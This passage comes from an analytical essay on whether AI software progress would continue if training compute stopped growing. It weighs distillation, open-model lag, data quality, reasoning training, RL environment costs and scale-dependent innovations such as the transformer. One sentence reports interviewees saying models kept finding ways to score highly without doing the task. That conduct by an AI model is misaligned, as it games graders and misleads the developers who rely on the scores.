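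For the 14-billion-parameter student, too, the compute total depends heavily on whether the teacher's training is counted. Alibaba used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the original Qwen model, and training DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴. The distillation data came to about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the student on that data took about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02% of what Alibaba had already used. By the standard count, which excludes the teacher, the student nearly equalled DeepSeek-R1 on MATH with less than half the compute, though DeepSeek released both on the same day. With the teacher included, the total is 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 1.5 times what DeepSeek-R1 took alone.

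Scher deliberately leaves out the teacher's compute, because developers who are catching up will normally have stronger models to learn from. That is reasonable for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will take little compute to reproduce, but wrong for estimating frontier progress during a hardware freeze, because the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to learn from.

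The savings are smaller across a broad range of abilities. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Followers can also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, even though it knew only the broad outline of the design. Epoch AI concludes that distillation and copying mainly help followers keep up, and that they would have to find better methods themselves to overtake the leaders.

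### How far open models lag

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a way to check how quickly developers catch up, since their developers mostly follow richer competitors. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the latest study, estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

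The lag is longer on some other measures. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if the open model's central score had to exceed the closed model's. *How far behind are open models?* estimated four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to train for. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, so all of these figures could be too low.

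We can't infer efficiency from a lag in months unless we also know how much compute each model used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142 on the ECI in February 2025 with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched that score three months later with an eighth of the compute. Software progress of 10× a year would account for only 1.8× in three months, leaving a factor of more than four unexplained. DeepSeek may already have had more efficient methods, or it may have learned from stronger models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Whatever the explanation, a gap between two developers at one moment is different from progress over time.

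The lag has also been fairly stable. Epoch AI found that it averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, only slightly less than in early 2026. This suggests that much of the followers' progress depends on the leaders continuing to move ahead. If followers could keep improving at catch-up rates without the leaders' help, they should have overtaken the leaders by now.

### Better models without larger training runs

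The best evidence that algorithmic progress can advance the frontier comes from a period when training compute for the best models grew slowly. The largest training runs grew about 5× a year, but the largest models were often not the best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 did. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five models, though some of the compute figures, including GPT-5's, are speculative.

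| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI relied mainly on scale. The model used about 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 12 points higher. At 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase, compute alone should have added 11 to 14. tmychow made a similar extrapolation from the Llama 3 models in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* and found GPT-4.5 on or above the trend. The larger run therefore improved the model about as much as expected, but there is little sign of additional gains from two years of software progress. Extra compute may also help less at this scale, and better software may have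 made up the difference.

GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points with about a sixth of the compute. Its score of 150 was a record, so this was an advance at the frontier. OpenAI did this by focusing on post-training a smaller model with the methods behind reasoning models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI record rose by 24 points in 2.4 years. The threefold growth in compute explains about 5 of those points. At the Llama exchange rate, the other 19 are equivalent to a 45–150× increase in compute, or 5–8× a year. This is well below Scher's 16–60× but still fast. The estimate also includes the benefit of letting GPT-5 use more compute on each answer, and most of the gain came with reasoning models rather than steadily.

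Although total training compute stayed low, the part spent on post-training was growing very quickly. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could then increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further growth would soon require much larger runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. During a hardware freeze, developers could also shift compute toward post-training, but only until they had no room to shift more.

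OpenAI's total research compute was also growing. Using projections reported in the press, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. GPT-5 therefore shows that the frontier can advance without a larger final run, but it does not show whether OpenAI would have found the necessary methods with a fixed budget for experiments.

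The distillation problem may apply here too, since developers can use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 generated training data for GPT-5, the combined total would be about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 would no longer have taken less compute than GPT-4.5.

### The faster trend since reasoning models

The faster progress that began with reasoning models has continued. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The new trend also started almost 5 points above the old one, or about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. A single improvement would have produced the jump but not the two years of faster growth that followed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra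 scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, almost exactly on the line Epoch AI had fitted to earlier models.

It is less clear that reasoning training caused all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March 2024, using time horizons measured by the evaluation group METR. It also finds that several models without built-in reasoning fit the faster trend. Developers may have been improving post-training before they released anything called a reasoning model.

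The acceleration in the index may also not extend to all capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers during training. The fourth, based on machine learning tasks in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

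The ECI trend is weaker evidence about a compute plateau than the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because compute was not even roughly constant over the period it covers. Total spending on compute kept rising, and developers also had models use more compute on each answer.

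## How much of the gain comes from data and post-training

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software had improved 10× a year over that period, DeepSeek-V3's recipe would be close to a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Even 3× a year implies a gain of roughly 600×. In its guide to software progress, Epoch AI finds the million-fold gain hard to believe, because both models are transformers and the design changes between them look too modest to explain it.

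Besides new designs, the usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency can include gains from better training text, post-training and innovations that save more compute in larger runs, such as the transformer. These gains would be affected differently if the supply of chips stopped growing, because some need mainly ideas, while others use up text, compute or money.

### Old recipes and new text

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) ran the most direct test of data against algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and many smaller settings. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on the whole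 web and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these recipes and corpora, at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each combination, they looked for the best balance between parameters and data. Because the corpora differed, they couldn't compare the models by prediction error, so they used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They expressed the results as compute-equivalent gains over the 2019 recipe and corpus.

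| What changed | Gain, 2019–2025 | Gain per year | Interval (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

The first two totals are for the largest budget, and the third is six years of growth at 1.57× a year. Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

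They also tested whether new recipes need new data. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus and found that a fixed bonus for each recipe plus a fixed bonus for each corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores. They conclude that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. The gains in the table seem to overlap more than that, since fully independent gains of 12.0× and 3.7× would multiply to 44×, three times the joint gain. The results are also noisy because they trained each combination only once.

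The measured gain from data depends considerably on the benchmark. Models trained on The Pile, a corpus that includes computer code, patents and medical papers, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such text is little help with general questions in English. A programming test might well have reversed the order. Some of the measured data progress therefore comes from a closer match between the training text and the test.

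The bigger worry is that these runs were small; Grok 4 took about 50 million times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which tends to work worse than using a bigger corpus of lower average quality. Small runs may also understate the value of work on models, because much of that work made large runs possible by keeping training stable and preventing chips from running out of memory. At the frontier, the 12.0× estimate for data may therefore be too high and the 3.7× estimate for models too low.

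The joint rate of 1.57× a year is well below every central estimate from released models. The experiment leaves out post-training, synthetic data, text written by paid experts and improvements in handling long inputs, any of which could explain some of the difference.

### The case that most progress is data progress

A year earlier, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had proposed much the same experiment and predicted that data would account for most of the gain. Millidge thinks forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, because the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading about what researchers have been improving. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained on lightly filtered web pages,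 while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

Millidge compares the gain from data and post-training to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. A child drilled for an exam will score higher than an equally gifted child who has never seen one. Llama 2 probably still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008 than newer models do, but benchmarks don't test for it.

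Millidge admits having no detailed evidence, and the Qwen3 example does not separate the effect of better data from that of more compute. Qwen3's corpus was larger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. Patel and Han's experiment holds compute fixed and supports the same conclusion, though only for very small models.

If Millidge is right, the importance of data should depend on how researchers measure capability. Training on worked exam problems raises exam scores but does little to help a model predict the next word of a Wikipedia article. Better data is therefore a poor explanation for the 2.7× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found using prediction error, but a much better one for the faster rates that others have found using benchmarks.

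### Five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, makes the same point about measurement and divides software progress into five kinds:

- **Core learning algorithms**, such as architectures and optimizers. Byrnes guesses that everything since the transformer adds up to less than 10× from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year.
- **Methods that make long inputs practical.** Byrnes considers these important but can't put a number on them.
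- **Optimizations for particular hardware**, which keep chips busy or let them calculate with less precise numbers.
- **Better data**, including expert-written material, synthetic text and distillation.
- **Changes that an efficiency factor describes badly**, such as training models to reason at length, to handle images or to use tools.

Hardware optimization has a ceiling, since a chip can't exceed 100% of its peak speed. According to figures collected by a commenter, large training runs achieved 30% of peak in 2019 and between 38% and 55% from 2022 to 2025. Engineers had to work hard to keep utilisation at that level, because larger clusters lose more time to communication between chips. Byrnes suspects that some published rates count the gains from this work twice. If a company buys more chips, sees utilisation fall from 60% to 40% and then restores it, the repair looks like a 1.5× software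 gain, but the growth in compute already includes it. With a fixed set of chips, engineers could concentrate on raising utilisation, but a developer at 40% could make a one-time gain of at most 2.5×.

Byrnes checks the classification against nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat can train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. Byrnes splits the 600-fold saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, by a combined 40×, or 1.7× a year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57×, and data again has the larger share, at 56% of the combined reduction on a log scale. The agreement is only mild support, since Byrnes's split is a guess and both comparisons start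 from GPT-2 and use similar text.

Byrnes has no experience training language models, and readers who know the field have objected to parts of the scheme. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the underlying experiments had not tested, including an optimizer, Muon, that may provide a 2× gain by itself. The same reader noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, a result that no published algorithm explained. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books. Another reader argued that it makes little sense to separate data from algorithms when a new training method makes the data useful. This is a serious problem for any attempt to separate the two, especially in post-training.

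### What reasoning training was worth

Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated how much extra pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the ratio was about 9, though reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute.

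Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1× to 100× and centre around 10×. If ordinary software progress is 3× a year, a 10× gain from one innovation equals about two years of progress.

Not all of this is training efficiency, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Ho and Berg separated the two effects for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which works with or without extended thinking, by assuming that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. About half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, remained with extended thinking switched off. A tenfold gain would then be roughly 3× from training and 3× from longer answers, which take more compute every time someone uses the model. Even without extended thinking, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one.

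The gain was also uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement, including one for creative writing and one for guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics, where answers are easy to check, gained far more.

### What developers pay for tasks

Reasoning training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt and training reinforces whatever worked. It needs tasks and environments in which to attempt them, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website. Chris Barber and Jean-Stanislas Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack.

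Spending on experts and environments is large but smaller than spending on compute. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is about a quarter of the $4.1 billion that, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent on training models in 2025. ForkLog reported that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, or growth of about 1.5× a year. OpenAI's research compute alone should cost around $19 billion in 2026, roughly twice as much as in 2025.

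*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* reaches the opposite conclusion, but it compares human data with the marginal compute of training, not with everything a laboratory spends on research. Costs per task are fairly close. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, which builds environments, that developers use about $2,400 of compute on each task.

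Demand for human experts is still rising. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi (2026), citing The Information. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts. By October, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

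### Which gains could continue on fixed hardware

Gains from filtering look the most likely to run out. Most of the corpora that Patel and Han tested are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much choosing better subsets of the same pages can help. Progress could still be quick until that limit is reached. Patel and Han report a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of this work consists of training models on different data and comparing the results, which AI systems may soon do by themselves. Those systems would still need compute for the tests.

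Synthetic text is not limited by the supply of web pages, but generating it takes compute. A model uses about two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to train on one. If a developer generates text with a model the same size as the one being trained and keeps all of it, each token takes a third more compute than a token from the web. If the developer keeps only the best tenth, each remaining token takes 26 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. A fixed compute budget then covers less than a quarter as many tokens, so each must improve the model more than four times as much to match web text. Generating the text with a smaller model, or reusing it in several training runs, would reduce the compute needed per token.

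Reinforcement learning uses up both compute and tasks. The model learns by comparing better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need a constant supply of harder tasks as models improve. Compute for reasoning training also cannot grow faster than total training compute for long, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted in 2025, so it would soon stop growing in a hardware freeze.

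Buying better tasks is more promising, because it takes money and expert time but no new chips. A million tasks at $1,000 each would cost $1 billion, and by Mechanize's estimate, training on them would take another $2.4 billion of compute. If compute is the scarce input, it makes sense to pay more for each task to avoid wasting compute on broken ones. Better tasks would count as software progress, since the model would learn more from the same number of FLOP. They would be much harder to pay for if a shortage of money had caused the compute plateau.

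Money might not be enough either. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that experts were easy to find but hard to manage, and that models kept finding ways to score highly without doing the task. In *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Stephanie Palazzolo describes experts who struggle to find anything left to teach the models. Millidge sees a deeper problem, which is that models still cannot learn efficiently if developers have to pay people to demonstrate every skill, and that covering all human work this way would be very slow and expensive.

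### Would a shortage of data stop progress?

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed reply to such worries. Forethought expects a shortage of data to slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without any growth in hardware.

Part of the reply is that software progress reduces the need for data as well as compute, so it doesn't require an ever larger corpus, and researchers can use the same text in every experiment. AI systems also wouldn't need millions of examples of every job if they first invented a method of learning as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects such a method to carry over to new kinds of work, as the transformer did from text to images and sound.

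Forethought gives more weight to data quality. Developers have so far improved it mostly by getting closer to the best human work, through filtering or by hiring experts. To go beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the result. Forethought also describes a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but a technique newly invented by an AI system would come with none. The system could write its own, though this would take resources.

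Forethought thinks these handicaps affect every step about equally, so they don't prevent acceleration. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress still speeds up. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole process take more than twice as long. It adds that data in many areas has already come close to the best human level, perhaps without a slowdown, which would suggest a small effect.

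This calculation assumes that the handicap stays constant. If it doubled with each step, from 1.5× to 3× to 6×, all three advances would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. This could happen if checking the quality of new examples became much harder as the examples went further beyond human ability. Forethought points out that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is usually easier than solving it. This is true of mathematics and programming, but less clearly true of choosing a good research direction.

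The reply also applies mainly once AI systems already do AI research as well as people. Forethought is much less confident about the years before that. It thinks limits on data are already reducing the gains from pre-training and could significantly delay the automation of AI research if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly. A compute plateau that began in those years would make the problem worse, because developers would have to take the compute for synthetic data and long reasoning from their experiments and final training runs.

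## Innovations whose benefit grows with scale

Some of the most important methods save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, so no single number can express their benefit. The transformer needs about eight times less compute than the design it replaced in tiny runs and, if the trend continues, hundreds or thousands of times less in large ones. Much of the progress that appears to come from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that become more valuable as runs grow. That part of software progress would stop if compute plateaued.

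### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach and colleagues replace the single factor with a function, f. If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same performance with C / f(C). The function changes with C for a scale-dependent innovation but is constant for a scale-independent one, so a test at one size is enough for the latter.

How fast it changes depends on the scaling laws of the two methods. Reducible loss is the part of a model's prediction error that more compute can remove. Suppose it falls as a power of compute under both methods, but faster under the new one:

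old method: reducible loss = K · C^(−a)

new method: reducible loss = K′ · C^(−a′), with a′ greater than a

A developer who spends C on the new method gets a reducible loss of K′ · C^(−a′). To find the compute C_old with which the old method would have done as well, set the two losses equal:

K · C_old^(−a) = K′ · C^(−a′)

Solving for C_old gives

C_old = (K / K′)^(1/a) · C^(a′/a)

and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

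gain = (K / K′)^(1/a) · C^(a′/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. If a′ is greater than a, the gain grows with C, the compute the developer actually uses. (Gundlach and colleagues define f in terms of the old method's compute, which makes the power 1 − a/a′, but the gain for any pair of runs is the same.) The gain does not depend on the date, so it stops growing when compute stops growing.

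Suppose a is 0.06 and a′ is 0.09. The gain then grows as the square root of compute. If the two methods are equally efficient at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new one is 10 times as efficient at 10²⁰, 100 times at 10²² and 1,000 times at 10²⁴. For a developer whose runs grow 5× a year, the advantage over the old method grows by √5, or about 2.2×, each year, even without further innovations. If its runs then stay at 10²⁴ FLOP, the advantage stays at 1,000 times.

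### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues investigated which innovations produced the 22,000× efficiency gain that other researchers had estimated for the years up to 2023. In a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with its predecessor and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers that pass between its layers. The AdamW optimizer gave a 1.67× gain over plain gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, the formula inside each artificial neuron, gave 1.17×. New schedules for the size of training steps made less than a 5% difference.

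The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of these changes gives 3.55×, but a transformer without any of the four needed only 1.33 times as much compute as one with all four. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

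Comparing whole architectures gave a very different result. Before the transformer, the standard design for language was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time. The researchers trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. To match a modern transformer, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at the low end of the range and 29 times at the high end. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. By the formula above, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4× for each tenfold increase in compute. A transformer close to the original 2017 design had an exponent of 0.089, so the benefit of later refinements seems to be nearly independent of scale.

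The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most additional compute into larger models. Two years later, the Chinchilla study showed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The older advice does little harm in small runs but leaves large models increasingly short of text. Using the Chinchilla formula, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 for one of 10²³, but they did not test this by experiment.

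They then extended these curves along the historical growth in training compute and multiplied in the other gains, for a total of 3,360× by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total. The other changes amount to about 2.7×, which matches the 1.33× from transformer refinements multiplied by an assumed 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token.

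The study first appeared in November 2025, and the revised version changed several figures:

| Result | November 2025 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM, low end of the range | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM, high end of the range | 26× | 29× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share of log gain from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |
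| Factor still missing from 22,000× | 3.2× | 6.5× |

The total halved because it is very sensitive to the exponents. When the researchers changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The upper end exceeds 22,000×, so the missing factor of 6.5 may not be real. If it is, better data, better tokenization or many small innovations could explain it. The two scale-dependent changes contributed most of the gain in every variant.

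### The rate depends on the baseline

Scale dependence also means that the measured rate of software progress depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year, changing only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of these models rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays constant at 2× relative to an ordinary transformer. As long as compute grows, a forecaster who uses an old enough baseline can keep recording rapid progress even if nobody improves on the current method.

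Some published rates are more exposed to this problem than others. The regression by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues covers both LSTMs and transformers, and it assumes that a year of progress brings the same benefit at every scale. The transformer's advantage, which grows with scale, can therefore look like a steady flow of new methods.

Estimates based on the least compute needed for a fixed capability are less distorted by innovations whose benefit grows with scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers cuts the compute needed for a given test score by a fixed factor, however large the biggest training runs become. If the compute needed for that score keeps falling, developers must have found better methods or data, adopted existing ones late, or taken a shortcut such as distillation. Scaling up an old innovation can't by itself produce the catch-up rates of 10× or more a year.

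### Sorting innovations by scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven innovations into compute-dependent and compute-independent groups and estimated their gains from published results. The compute-dependent group had the largest gains: 20–50× for the transformer, 7–11× for mixture-of-experts and 4.8–7× for sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent group included rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order, at 1.7×, and layer normalisation, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range, at 1.67×. It also included FlashAttention, which makes the attention calculation two to four times faster by arranging it to suit a chip's memory, but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP.

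In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) guessed that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the study's estimates give 86–89%, close to the 88% Gundlach and colleagues found. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures depend heavily on the transformer and on comparisons that don't hold everything else equal.

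Josephson offers multi-query attention as an example of a compute-dependent innovation. A transformer has many attention heads, each relating tokens in a different way. While generating text, it normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every head and every earlier token. In multi-query attention, all the heads share the same keys and values, so a model with 32 heads needs only a thirty-second of the memory to store them. When Noam Shazeer introduced the method in 2019, models were small and memory was rarely a problem. As models grew and texts became longer, the method became a standard way to save memory.

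The method is an awkward example of training efficiency, however, because training took about 13 microseconds per token with or without it in Shazeer's tests. When the finished model generated text, the method cut the time per token in the part of the model that produces output from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a 12.1× speedup. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could use this to run more copies of a model, but it wouldn't make a training run of a given size produce a better one.

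Sanderson and colleagues also tested most of their list on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how many training steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model.

| Innovation | Group | Gain, 50M model | Gain, 110M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
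| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both independent changes plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

As expected, the two compute-dependent innovations hurt performance in the smaller model and had almost no effect in the larger one, where their reported gains were just below 1. Those gains are inconsistent with the study's error results, because both larger variants ended with a slightly lower error than the unmodified model. By the study's definition, that should mean a gain of at least 1.

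The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent innovations also changed with scale, falling by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training well before the models had finished improving. Still, a gain that shrinks with scale would help less during a hardware plateau than one that stays constant, because researchers could find it easily in small experiments and then lose most of it in a frontier run.

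### Would software progress stall?

Even if most past gains came from scaling up a few methods, a rough test suggests that software progress would have continued at about half the pace had compute stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* includes this test, using figures from the November 2025 version of the Gundlach study. With compute growing as it did, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen 155×, doubling about every 13 months.

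Even the slower pace overstates later progress, because nearly all of the 155× comes from the transformer, which researchers found at the start of the period. If compute had frozen just after the transformer appeared, the other scale-independent gains in the revised study would have come to 2.7× over the six years to 2023, or 18% a year. The Chinchilla correction would have added almost nothing at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Patel and Han, who also held compute fixed, found a similar 24% a year for model recipes.

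Part of the 2.7× may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts models. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain was still rising with compute. The results differ too much to establish the size of the gain, but neither supports treating it as a constant 2×.

One reason to doubt that a freeze would be so damaging is that the evidence for scale dependence comes from very small runs. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, but the extrapolation continues to about 10²³, a million times more compute. Epoch AI's guide calls this kind of extrapolation heroic and notes that scale dependence might vary with scale. If the two curves became parallel just beyond the measured range, the transformer's gain would stay near 29×, and scaling would explain little of the 22,000×.

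The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs. Better settings could reduce the gap, as they did for plain gradient descent. Researchers had long thought it much worse than newer optimizers for training transformers. Earlier evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little difference in scaling exponents between architectures, and one of speech models that found a steeper curve for transformers.

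The study also leaves out post-training and takes its figures for data from other papers. Post-training and data both matter more now than they did before 2023. In Patel and Han's experiment, better text contributed more than better model recipes. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more natural explanation than scale-dependent innovations for the recent progress made without much extra training compute.

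The benefits of data and post-training improvements can also depend on scale, though not always in the same direction. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering helps less as compute grows and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Reinforcement learning probably helps more at larger scale, because small models fail too many tasks to learn much from them. Several studies have found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought would be surprised if reinforcement learning weren't somewhat scale-dependent, but nobody has measured its gain as a function of compute. If compute froze at today's frontier, developers would still have models large enough for reinforcement learning to work.

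The hardest objection to assess is that researchers may still find much better methods. A new architecture could improve much faster with scale than the transformer does, or many scale-independent improvements could add up. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's guide, suspects that such innovations are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would have found them already, but can't rule out that automated researchers would find them.

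Forethought imagines innovations in pools that each open at a certain level of compute. In a freeze, no new pools open and researchers gradually exhaust the ones they have. But a pool that opens at 10²⁷ FLOP could be much richer than those available at 10¹⁸. If so, the disappointing record at small scale is a poor guide to what would happen in a freeze at the frontier.

### How often companies measure progress

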